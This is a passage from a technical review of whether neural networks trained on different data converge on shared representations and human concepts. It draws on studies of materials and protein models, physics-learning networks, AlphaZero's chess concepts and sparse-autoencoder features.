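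Suppose one restricted system is trained on microscope images of steel and another on mechanical test records. These results suggest that both might separate tool steels from stainless steels but disagree about which tool steels are most alike, and an engineer would often need to know that. Two systems trained on the same kind of measurements would probably agree in more detail.

### Untrained networks agree too

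Calibration compares the similarity between two networks with chance, but it is also useful to compare it with the similarity between untrained networks. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models, whose weights were still random.

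Usama and Chang didn't calibrate these scores, and their models had far more columns than there were problems, so much of the CKA could be due to chance. But neighbor overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and its chance level here is below 0.01.

A likely reason is that an untrained network transforms its input in a random but fixed way that tends to keep inputs with many words in common close together. Two untrained networks can therefore represent the same problems as similar without having learned anything about what the problems mean. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it breaks up pairs that match in wording as well as pairs that match in meaning. A calibrated score above zero shows that two networks respond to their inputs in related ways, but they may not have learned to do so.

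Usama and Chang conclude that training drives networks apart, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis seems to imply. That conclusion may be too strong. Untrained networks are similar in how they represent wording, and training could replace some of that similarity with a smaller amount of similarity in how they represent meaning. The score would then fall even as the networks came to share more knowledge. Similarity due to wording is less of a problem when comparing pictures with captions, since pixels and words have no surface features in common.

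Their other results make it harder to treat similarity as a sign of shared understanding. The models were more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved, with a CKA of 0.897 against 0.830. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. This fits the view that learners converge where few solutions work, though they offered the explanation only after seeing the result.

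The models were also much more alike in their earlier layers, where they take in a problem, than in the layers closer to the answer. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a simple detector could begin to tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. A detector trained on one model could predict with 66 percent accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, slightly better than the 63 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. But when the researchers removed the information that the detector used, the models changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of their answers, which shows that networks can share information that has little effect on what they do.

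### What a shared representation is about

Even perfect similarity wouldn't establish what two networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose something in an animal's brain becomes active whenever it sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. It could represent dogs and occasionally be mistaken, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and never be mistaken. It would be active at the same times in either case, so we can't tell which it represents just from when it is active.

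A steel network could raise the same difficulty. In its training images, small grains might always appear with many dark lines, because the laboratory uses a chemical that darkens the boundaries between grains. A second network trained on the same images could have the same representation, giving a similarity score of 1, but an engineer couldn't tell from the score whether the networks represent grain size or dark lines. If another laboratory used a different chemical, the engineer might discover that "small grains" was the wrong label.

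Landau and Keren draw on philosophers who think that what a representation is about depends on its function. On this account, researchers need to find out which parts of a network use a quantity, and how the quantity helps the network succeed or causes it to fail. The steel network's quantity would be about grain size if it helped the network predict strength because grain size affects strength, and if the network made errors whenever the lines did not match the grains.

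They mainly dispute the claim that convergence reveals the structure of reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that languages, images and sounds share an underlying organization, but rejects the Platonic explanation as bad metaphysics. Readers could understand a restricted system even if that explanation is wrong, as long as capable learners tend to find the same useful structure and people find it too.

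### From similar patterns to shared concepts

Networks can share a concept and still get a low similarity score. Suppose two networks both record the temperature of a furnace exactly, but each also records a thousand things that the other doesn't. Those extra things will largely determine which inputs are neighbors, so neighbor overlap could be close to zero even though both networks have the concept of temperature. The five pictures show the reverse, a perfect neighbor score for networks that seem to divide the world differently.

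The conditions for a natural latent don't depend on distances, so the theory doesn't predict that distances will match. The finding that distances don't converge is therefore weak evidence against natural abstractions, and the finding that neighbors do converge is only weak evidence for them.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) comes closer to comparing concepts. It proposes that a network represents an object as a sum of a few attributes, each with its own direction in the network's vector space. Different networks should represent an object with the same attributes, but may give those attributes different weights and directions.

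This would explain how neighbors can converge while distances do not. In the example with five pictures, both networks might have the attributes "moves" and "alive". If network A gives more weight to movement and network B to life, A will put the dog near the bus and B will put it near the rose. The networks would then have the same concepts and differ only in how they weight them.

To test the idea, the researchers used sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from language, image and mixed models. These small networks learn to rewrite each representation, a list of numbers, as a short selection from a large dictionary of features. Each input used between 32 and 128 of the dictionary's 16,384 features. Neighbor overlap was usually higher for the selected features than for the original lists, especially between image models and language models. The best one-to-one match the researchers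 found between two models' features was far better than any they found after shuffling the inputs.

They also found that language models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The shortfall in agreement shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, which is how random error usually shrinks as data accumulate. Some of the disagreement between networks may therefore be noise that more data would remove. A restricted system would have the most trouble with unusual materials, because it has few samples of them, and its users may care about those materials most.

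These results are some of the better evidence that networks share something like concepts, but the models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest language models. Sparse autoencoders also don't find a unique set of features. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several, so a match between two dictionaries partly depends on how the researchers built them. Two networks may also share a feature that neither uses.

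A more direct experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could train two differently designed networks on different measurements of the same steels, find a feature in the first that tracks grain size, and check whether a feature in the second matches it on new samples, including some from laboratories that use other methods. They could also change the feature in each network and see whether predictions about cracking change in the same way. They would need many steels that differ only slightly, so that the features couldn't match just by separating broad categories, and they would need to repeat the comparison with untrained networks. If matches became more common as the networks became more capable, that would be good evidence that concepts converge.

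The same experiment could test the theory of natural latents, which predicts which features the networks should share and so is more specific than any similarity score. Researchers could check each feature of the first network for mediation and redundancy before looking for its counterpart in the second. If both networks make the same predictions and their features fully account for those predictions, the second network should contain the information in every feature of the first that passes both tests. Features that fail either test could differ between the networks.

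## Does the convergence come from the world or from human-made data?

Most of the networks compared so far learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. A restricted system would have no captions or articles to learn from. If the networks converged because their data already reflected human categories, their convergence is much weaker evidence that a restricted system would learn the same concepts.

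The critic who disputed whether temperature belongs to the gas thinks the convergence comes from human-made data. The critic argues that web text, Wikipedia and the usual photograph collections are all snapshots of the human internet, so networks that learn from them agree on whatever is common to the way people picture and describe things. Networks also share design features, such as a bias toward simple, smooth solutions, which the critic says could lead them to similar answers.

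Models of molecules and materials are a better test, because the forces between atoms don't depend on how anyone describes them.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. That total includes a random baseline and counts each of three general language models three times, once for each prompting method. Some models read a molecule as a line of SMILES, a notation for atoms and bonds, while others take the element and position of every atom. The protein models take either an amino acid sequence or a folded structure.

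The researchers used five datasets: small organic molecules (QM9), larger and more varied molecules (OMol25), inorganic materials at equilibrium (sAlex), inorganic materials that include distorted structures (OMat24), and proteins. They ran 50,000 structures from each through the models and recorded the activations of the last layer before the output. Their main score, CKNNA, is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of structures that are close neighbors in both models.

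Models with the same kind of input agreed strongly. Models that read SMILES also agreed with models that take atomic positions, with higher scores than researchers had found between vision and language models. Edamadaka and colleagues partly explain this by noting that the QM9 molecules are close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the pattern of bonds, which SMILES records, largely determines where the atoms are. The language models also agreed with the chemistry models when given SMILES, but one of them produced something close to noise when given lists of coordinates.

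Models that take different inputs agreed most on proteins. Sequence models and structure models agreed nearly twice as well as the best such pairs for small molecules, perhaps because sequence models learn how proteins fold. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simpler explanation. Among 50,000 proteins, a protein's 25 nearest neighbors may be its close evolutionary relatives, which have similar sequences and structures. Two models could then agree just by recognizing families. That agreement would still come from the world, since people didn't write the sequences, but it would require much less understanding of proteins.

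Edamadaka and colleagues also ranked the materials models by how accurately they predicted the energies of 1,000 OMat24 structures. More accurate models had representations more like those of UMA Medium, the most accurate one. For small molecules, more accurate models similarly tended to have representations closer to those of a model called Orb V3. The exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the molecules' energies well but didn't resemble the other good models.

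Finally, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of each model's representations, which is the smallest number of variables that could describe them. A wire coiled up in a room extends in three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is one because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it. The estimates were about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex, and 10 for OMat24 and OMol25, and they varied little among chemistry and materials models with different designs and training data. On QM9, the language models and the random baseline had much higher values, so not every model produces low values on this data. But two models can have the same intrinsic dimension and represent different information, just as map coordinates and a parcel's price and weight are both pairs of numbers.

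### Agreement that comes with failure

Most of the materials models had not been trained on molecules like those in OMol25, and they predicted the molecules' energies badly. Nearly all of them collapsed onto what Edamadaka and colleagues call a low-information representation, whereas their representations would have scattered if each had failed in its own way. The representations captured almost the same information about the molecules and lacked the features needed for accurate predictions.

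The researchers saw this most clearly with a measure called information imbalance. It takes the nearest neighbor of each structure in one model and finds how that neighbor ranks in the other. The result is close to 0 if the neighbor is always near the top of the second model's list and close to 1 if its rank is random. For OMol25, most pairs of models scored close to 0 in both directions. For the familiar OMat24 materials, the weaker models scored much higher, which means that each had learned something different. (CKNNA went the other way and was lower for the unfamiliar molecules, so the models' agreement there was about the overall arrangement and not about the closest neighbors.)

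The collapse weakens the case for treating similarity as a sign that networks have found the structure of the world, because these networks were alike partly in what they all missed. Usama and Chang found something related in language models, which were more alike on problems that most of them failed. This should especially worry developers of a restricted system, who would mostly want it for alloys that nobody has made.

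The causes of similarity also differed between the two kinds of input. On familiar materials, training data mattered more than architecture, which fits the critic's explanation from shared data. Models with an architecture called eSEN that were trained on OMat24 were more like EqV2 models trained on the same data than like eSEN models trained on another dataset. On unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture grouped together whatever their training data, which fits the explanation from shared design. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that limited data still shapes today's materials models and that none yet has a universal representation.

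### What would survive closer checks

Shared data could also explain why accurate models are more alike. Of the 34 models that take atomic positions, 30 were trained on at least one of OMat24, sAlex and MPTrj, and the first two build on the same database. UMA Medium was trained partly on OMat24, so any other model trained on OMat24 would tend to predict its energies well and also to resemble UMA Medium, even if neither had learned anything universal. The best evidence against this explanation is that the trend also appears within model families. EqV2 models trained on the same data converged further as they became larger and more accurate.

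However, larger models can look more alike by chance, and Shi and colleagues point out that Edamadaka and colleagues didn't calibrate their scores against shuffled pairings. Edamadaka and colleagues compared only one layer of each model, so depth isn't a concern, but width should affect some of their measures more than others.

| Measure | What it depends on | Likely effect of calibration |
|---|---|---|
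| CKNNA | Close neighbors that both models share | Small, since chance overlap is about 25 in 50,000 |
| Distance correlation | All distances between structures | Unknown, and possibly large for wide models |
| Information imbalance | Ranks of neighbors | Small, since unrelated models score about 1 at any width |
| Intrinsic dimension | One model at a time | None, since there is no pairing to shuffle |

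The agreement on neighbors and the collapse on unfamiliar molecules would therefore probably survive. The trend for small molecules is the most doubtful result, because it rests on distance correlation over only 1,000 molecules. The trend for materials also comes from 1,000 structures. Each structure's 25 nearest neighbors were therefore 2.5 percent of the sample, so the trend may concern only broad groups.

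Shi and colleagues argue that calibration also needs baselines that preserve uninteresting causes of agreement, such as caption length when researchers compare pictures with text. For crystals, the obvious candidate is a crystal's list of elements, which every model receives as part of its input.

Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, compared two materials models, ORB-v3 and UMA-S. After they removed the effect of the elements, neighbor overlap was only 0.248, but the two models still contained much the same information. They trained simple predictors of nine properties on one model's representations, then used a linear map to convert the other model's representations into a form the same predictors could use. On a scale where 1 is perfect, scores changed by at most 0.05 for all nine properties in one direction,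 and by at most 0.06 for eight of the nine in the other. An engineer who wants to read a system's output needs this kind of translation more than matching neighborhoods.

Some of that information required no learning. Models with random weights did nearly as well on density and stiffness, where training added only 0.03 to 0.06 to the score. Training added 0.27 to 0.30 for the band gap, which determines whether a material conducts electricity, even though neither model was trained on band gaps. Transfer from one model to the other is therefore much better evidence of shared learning for the band gap than for density.

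Researchers don't yet agree on which of these models are alike. Edamadaka and colleagues found that some Orb V3 models strongly resemble MACE models, while a 2026 study by Li and Walsh found almost no neighbor overlap between them. Shi and colleagues note that Edamadaka's study averaged over all the atoms in a structure, while Li and Walsh compared single atoms. Two models could represent whole crystals similarly but represent the atoms in them differently.

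### Networks that learn physical theories

The materials models were trained on databases that people had built over many years. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained networks only on simulated motion. Their networks receive the position x and velocity y of an object, such as a weight on a spring, a pendulum or a planet, and predict its acceleration. For each system, a network learns one function of x and y. A final layer shared by all the systems combines 172 expressions built from x, y and the derivatives of that function.

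Physicists have two standard ways to describe motion with a single function. The Hamiltonian is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, and the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For a spring, in suitable units, the Hamiltonian is ½y² + ½x², and the acceleration is minus its derivative with respect to x. The Lagrangian is ½y² − ½x², and the acceleration is its derivative with respect to x. Both give an acceleration of −x, so data from a spring can't be used to choose between the two descriptions.

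Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks on each system from different random starting weights and reduced the activity in each network's final layer to its main component. Because these components were strongly correlated across networks, Fu and colleagues concluded that two AI scientists do agree. But they also report that in the simple systems this component is mostly the true acceleration. Any two networks that predict correctly would agree on the acceleration, whatever theory each had learned.

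Their other result is more informative. When trained only on the spring or the pendulum, more than 90 percent of the networks learned something like a Hamiltonian. As Fu and colleagues added harder systems, including objects moving close to the speed of light, the networks shifted toward the Lagrangian and relied on fewer of the 172 expressions. With a spring alone, many of those expressions reduce to a multiple of x, so a network can use any of them. Far fewer work for a spring, a pendulum and a planet at once. This supports the argument that learners with more tasks have fewer solutions to choose from.

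However, the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian describe the same motion equally well, and the researchers' choice of what to measure decided which one the networks would share. The Hamiltonian method needs an object's momentum, but they gave the networks its velocity. For the spring these are the same number. Near the speed of light they differ, and then only the Lagrangian gives correct predictions from velocity. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the shift is therefore not very surprising.

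All the networks in the main experiments also had the same design, and people chose the 172 expressions. So the experiments are good evidence that physical data can narrow the choice among theories that people supplied, but weak evidence that learners with different designs would arrive at the same theory on their own.

### World models that start from photographs

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared world models on five simulated tasks, such as finding a way through a maze and moving a rope. Each model had an encoder, which turned images into features and stayed fixed during training, and a predictor, which learned how those features change. The models used different encoders but the same predictor design.

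The simulated tasks involve no captions, but the visual features come from encoders that were all pretrained on large collections of photographs taken by people. One of these encoders, SigLIP, was pretrained on photographs paired with text.

Li and colleagues checked whether the agreement between predictors just came from their encoders. Neighbor overlap was usually lower between two predictors after one round of training than between their encoders, but by the tenth round it had often risen again. The predictors didn't generally become more like their own encoders over that period, so learning the task seems to have created some new agreement. But every predictor used features from photographs, so the experiment can't show what would happen without them.

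The predictors that used ResNet, an older kind of encoder, never came to resemble the others. Poor performance might explain this on four of the five tasks, where ResNet gave the worst results. But in the maze it succeeded 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than three of the models with newer encoders, and its representations were still the least similar. The same environment and similar ability were not enough to produce similar representations when the encoder's design differed.

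Li and colleagues also used a small trained adapter to join the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. One combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded 90 percent of the time in the maze and 62 percent of the time in a harder task with a wall. The original models had succeeded 90 and 86 percent of the time in the wall task. When the first half came from MAE, a weaker model on that task, success with the wall fell to 2 percent or less. Good predictors therefore share some usable structure, but some of it was lost even when the adapter joined two strong ones.

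### Human instruments and human interests

The physics critic has a more general objection, which would apply even to a system that had never seen a photograph or a sentence. People decide what is worth measuring, and they design instruments around their own senses and theories. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because they had used theory to work out where to look for the Higgs boson. A defender of convergence might answer that narrow datasets are the problem, and that a system trained on satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and everything else would escape any one point of view. The critic replies that even that data would only show the world as people measure it.

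People can choose what to measure without determining the result. Astronomers expected Mercury's orbit to follow Newton's laws, but their measurements showed a discrepancy that Einstein's general relativity later explained. It still matters how much of the pattern in the data people put there, and that varies a great deal.

| Data | What people contributed | Would a restricted alloy system have it? |
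|---|---|---|
| Photographs with captions | Names, subjects and framing | No |
| SMILES text | A notation for bonds, and a choice of molecules | Perhaps |
| Atomic positions with calculated energies | Element labels, a choice of structures, and an approximate theory | Yes |
| Strength tests of steel bars | A choice of steels and instruments | Yes |

Captions reflect human categories, because a network that learns to predict the word "car" has to learn where people draw the line between cars and other things. In strength tests, people only collect the data. The measured force at which a bar breaks when pulled apart would be the same if no one had a word for "strong".

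Collected data can still carry traces of people. A predictor trained on UMA-S's full representations identified the symmetry class of crystals with a score of 0.897 out of 1. When Stepurko and Laulainen rotated 1,000 crystals at random, which doesn't change them physically, the score dropped to 0.408. The predictor had been relying on the orientation in which the database stores its crystals. They fixed this by switching to features that don't change under rotation.

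Choosing what to record can also create a pattern. Suppose half of all possible steels are hard, half resist rust, and the two properties are unrelated. If laboratories keep records only of steels with at least one of the two, every soft steel in the records will resist rust, but only half of the hard ones will. Two networks trained on those records would agree that soft steels don't rust, and both would be wrong about the steels nobody recorded.

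Calculated data raise a further difficulty because they reflect the theory used to calculate them. The energies in the materials databases come from density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. Of the 34 models that take atomic positions as input, 30 were trained on data from versions of the same approximation. That family of approximations underestimates band gaps by 30 to 50 percent, and Stepurko and Laulainen note that their predictors reproduce this error. Networks could therefore converge on a mistake in the theory as easily as on a fact about matter. MACE-OFF, the accurate model that didn't resemble the others, was trained on different molecules, with data calculated using a different approximation, which may explain why it differed.

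These traces matter less for a restricted system than captions would, because using the same instruments as metallurgists should help it share their concepts. The critic's objection is strong against the claim that any intelligence would find the same concepts, but a restricted system doesn't need that claim to be true. Its developers need concepts that still work on alloys outside the range people have chosen to test, and for those alloys, that choice could mislead the system and its readers in the same way.

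### How to separate the causes

Stepurko and Laulainen tested a version of ORB-v3 with the same design but trained on MPTrj and Alexandria, the database behind sAlex, instead of OMat24. Its scores differed from the original's by at most 0.012 across all nine properties, so changing the training data barely affected what a predictor could extract from the model. But the datasets have overlapping origins and rely on similar calculations, so the human contribution changed only a little.

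A proper test would vary the human contribution and the physics separately. Researchers could write a simulator in which artificial atoms attract and repel by a known rule, then collect one dataset that favors stable and useful structures, as human databases do, and another that selects structures at random. They would then change the force rule and collect data in the same two ways. They would train several network designs on each of the four datasets, giving each network its own arbitrary codes for the elements and its own random orientations so that no two networks shared a labeling or orientation convention.

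All the networks would then process the same new structures. If the world causes convergence, networks that learned the same forces should agree even when their data were collected differently, and networks that learned different forces should agree much less. If human selection is the cause, agreement should depend on how the data were collected. If network design is the cause, networks of the same type should agree whatever they learned.

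Testing untrained networks would show how much agreement comes from each design without training. To calibrate the scores, researchers should shuffle only among structures with the same elements and number of atoms, so that the effects of those features aren't mistaken for learning. They should also test whether a linear map carries particular quantities from one network to another, as Stepurko and Laulainen did.

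The same test with real materials would cost far more. An automated laboratory would have to make and measure randomly chosen alloys, including many that no engineer would want. Researchers would then compare a network trained on those alloys with one trained on the usual databases, to learn whether the two still share concepts such as toughness when only one was trained on the steels that people cared about.

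## Do systems trained without human examples arrive at human concepts?

Networks can agree with one another and still share few concepts with people. Researchers can test for human concepts directly by searching for them inside a network that learned without human examples. Nobody has done this with a full restricted system. The closest cases are a chess program that learned by playing itself, models that learned from protein and DNA sequences, and small networks that learned from simulated or filmed motion.

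The chess program has many concepts that players would recognize. The protein models have thousands of recognizable features and a larger number that match nothing in the databases. The physics networks predicted motion well, but unless researchers narrowed the choice of variables, the networks used ones that no physicist would have chosen.

### A chess program that learned from the rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero began with random weights and the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. It trained on no human games, so it can't have copied its concepts from people. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) therefore calls it an ideal independent test.

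AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win, and the search uses these to decide which lines of play to explore. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied only the network, which has 20 layers. They compared copies taken at many points during a million training steps.

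They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. They took some rules from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a strong chess engine whose programmers wrote its chess knowledge by hand, and added 116 of their own. One rule gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others score king safety or mobility (how freely the pieces can move).

The researchers looked for each concept with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a layer's representation by a weight and adds up the results. They chose the weights that brought this total closest to the concept's value on up to 100,000 positions, with a penalty that kept most weights near zero. They then tested these weights on 30,000 new positions. They did not change AlphaZero. A perfect probe scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, guessing scores 0, and a probe that is right 90 percent of the time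 scores 0.8.

A probe's high score is weak evidence that AlphaZero has learned a concept if a probe could do as well on the raw board. For example, a probe can calculate the difference in the number of pawns from the raw board because it is a sum over the squares. Whether the opponent can capture the queen depends on the relative positions of several pieces, which a weighted sum over the squares can't represent. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw board and on the network before training. For many concepts, both of these scores were low and the trained network's score was much higher, so AlphaZero had learned to calculate something close to those concepts.

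This result concerns how easily information can be extracted, which the theorems about natural latents leave out. Every concept in the set is a function of the board, so AlphaZero's input contained all the information from the start. Training could not add any, but it could make the information easier to extract, which a rising probe score measures. In chess, at least, training made human concepts easier to extract, although nothing in the training rewarded AlphaZero for this.

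McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts help predict AlphaZero's estimate of who will win. The concepts emerged in roughly the order a teacher might introduce them.

| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces) and space begin to predict AlphaZero's estimate |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it too |
| About 32,000 | Probe scores for many concepts start to climb steeply |
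| 128,000 | The piece values implied by AlphaZero's estimates settle near the standard ones |

The researchers estimated piece values by predicting AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from only the difference between the players' counts of each kind of piece. They averaged the results over three training runs that started from different random weights. The values were close to those beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine.

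Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor, studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he had seen the other results. The copy from step 32,000 beat the copy from step 16,000 in all 100 games, and Kramnik judged it much better at valuing the pieces. He found that the main improvement by step 64,000 was in judging king safety. His assessment, based only on the moves, agrees well with the table.

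### What a probe can't show

A probe finds a correlation, so it can detect a quantity that the network contains but doesn't use. For example, Stockfish's formula has a term called imbalance, which rewards certain combinations of pieces. A probe can read imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before its output, and the term has almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's estimate.

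A probe can also score well on a concept that only resembles the human one. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, sometimes in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture. Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over, so its formula can ignore it. The two programs seem to have different concepts of a good position because they divide the work differently between judging and searching, which fits the view that shared concepts depend on shared constraints. (Researchers later found a computation that looks ahead in Leela, another neural chess program, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers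 in a Frozen Chess Transformer* recounts.)

Some matches between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones weakened as AlphaZero became stronger. For example, the probe's score for Stockfish's measure of threats rose during training and then fell. This might be the pattern Hewitt and colleagues expect, in which the gap between human and machine concepts narrows while machines catch up and widens afterward. But Stockfish's formula only approximates what a grandmaster means by a threat, so the score could also have fallen because AlphaZero moved away from the formula and closer to the grandmaster's concept.

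Piece values came out much the same in each of three separate training runs, but runs differed in how Black replied to the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening. Experts now consider Black's two main replies about equally good. Two runs gave one of them a probability of around 90 percent, while the other two gave it less than 8 percent and strongly favored the alternative. This supports the idea that learners converge where few solutions work and may differ where several work equally well.

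The study's limits also make it less reassuring for a restricted system. All the test positions came from human games, so the results may not hold for positions that people rarely reach. When the researchers decomposed AlphaZero's activity into recurring patterns without a list of concepts, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

Several newer studies report interpretable features in chess networks, but some of these networks learned from human examples. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the features of MAIA-3 as highly interpretable. MAIA-3 learns to predict human players' moves, so its developers would expect it to have human concepts.

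### Features of protein models

Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe to detect it. With a sparse autoencoder, which Bangachev and colleagues used to compare networks, they decide what the features mean after training.

The method is useful because single neurons rarely stand for single concepts. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts, "helix" as (1, 0), "binds zinc" as (0, 1) and "sits in a membrane" as (1, 1). Each neuron then responds to two concepts. A reading of (1, 1) could mean that the protein segment is a helix that binds zinc, or just that it sits in a membrane. A sparse autoencoder instead expresses each reading through the few features that are active:

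x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the layer's list of numbers, b is a constant list, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately with as few active features as possible. The autoencoder would therefore represent (1, 1) with the membrane feature alone, which is usually right if most segments have few of the properties at once, but could be wrong if helices that bind zinc are common.

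*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to a small version of ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences without being given descriptions of what the proteins do. For each of the model's six layers, Simon and Zou expanded 320 neurons into a dictionary of about 10,000 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts annotate proteins with details such as binding sites and structural motifs.

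Simon and Zou counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of the feature's activity that falls inside the concept, with recall, the share of the concept that the feature covers. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, and at most 143 of the 433 concepts had a matching feature in any one layer. Among single neurons, the best layer had 46 matches, for 15 concepts. The matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. When Simon and Zou shuffled its weights and trained new autoencoders, no features matched the Swiss-Prot concepts, though hundreds responded to particular amino acids.

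How many features match human concepts depends a lot on how a match is defined. One feature responds only to two positions in the tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes, so its precision is perfect. But the annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall is 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou counted a region as covered if the feature responds anywhere inside it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. This is reasonable for finding enzymes, but it hides a difference between the human concept, which is the whole region, and the network's, which is two points in it.

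Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts still labeled less than 20 percent of the features. A longer list of concepts doesn't seem to help much. *RumiFold* (2026) used 9,276 concepts, about 21 times as many, on a newer protein-folding model that had also learned from standard descriptions of what proteins do. These concepts labeled 13.7 percent of the features, compared with 1.1 percent for an untrained dictionary. The two studies used different models and labeling rules, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but both left more than four-fifths of the features unlabeled.

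At the other extreme, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used GPT-5 to write descriptions for all 16,384 features of another protein model. A language model can describe almost any pattern if asked, so these descriptions don't show that people already had all those concepts. A description is only as good as its predictions about when the feature will be active on new proteins.

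A feature without a label may still represent something real, even something familiar. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because each motif takes a lot of laboratory work to find. Simon and Zou found a cluster of three features with no Swiss-Prot label and identified it as a detector of glycosyltransferases, a well-known group of enzymes. Other unlabeled features might be fragments of familiar concepts or artifacts of the autoencoder. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), who found both general features and features specific to one protein family in ESM-2, suggest that some unlabeled features with predictive value reflect mechanisms that biologists haven't discovered. No study has determined how many features belong to each of these groups.

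The labeled features also vary in how much they explain. Most of those in *RumiFold* detect whether a protein belongs to a particular family or contains a standard structural unit. Biologists have the same concepts, and evolution is the reason for both the features and the concepts. But knowing a protein's family doesn't necessarily explain how the protein works.

### Starting from the concept

Evo 2 is a model of DNA trained on 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model has features for genes, for the boundaries between the coding and noncoding parts of a gene, and for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. The features also marked coding regions in the woolly mammoth's genome, which wasn't in the training data.

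The blog post *contrastive feature search* describes the method used to find such features. To find a feature for coding DNA, a researcher runs the model on a stretch of perhaps 100,000 base pairs and records all 32,768 features at each position. The researcher then averages each feature over the coding positions and subtracts its average over the noncoding ones. This removes features that are active everywhere, such as one for bacterial DNA. The researcher takes the ten or so features with the largest remaining values and tests how well each one picks out coding DNA elsewhere.

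The post calls this approach "concept-first rather than feature-first". It is a sensible way to find a coding feature, but it can't measure what share of Evo 2's features match nothing known, because it examines only features selected using a human concept. Ranking features also always produces a top ten, even for a concept the model lacks, so the test on new DNA is essential.

That test gives mixed results. *LAMBDA*, a set of tests for finding prophages, includes an independent check of Evo 2's prophage feature. The feature was active in exactly the right places in some genomes, but noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.636 with the true locations, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations. Evo 2 evidently has information about prophages, but the feature its developers named doesn't quite match the biologists'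 concept.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested Evo 2 more broadly on annotations of human DNA. Autoencoder features were easier to interpret than the model's raw numbers in 42 of 55 tests, and 26 of those had an F1 above 0.7. These tests also began with concepts biologists already had.

### Familiar variables for pendulums and planets

Physics offers a cleaner test because physicists know which variables describe a simple system. Raban Iten and colleagues, in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), built a network called SciNet in two halves. The first half turns a set of observations into a few numbers. The second half receives those numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a later time. It has no access to the observations, as *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) explains, so the numbers must contain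 everything relevant to the question.

For a pendulum that gradually slows down, SciNet had room for three numbers and used two. They corresponded to the quantities a physicist would use, the strength of the force that pulls the pendulum back and the friction.

In another experiment, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them at later times. From Earth, Mars usually drifts one way across the stars but sometimes turns back. SciNet learned two combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun, so in a sense it rediscovered Copernicus's Sun-centered model.

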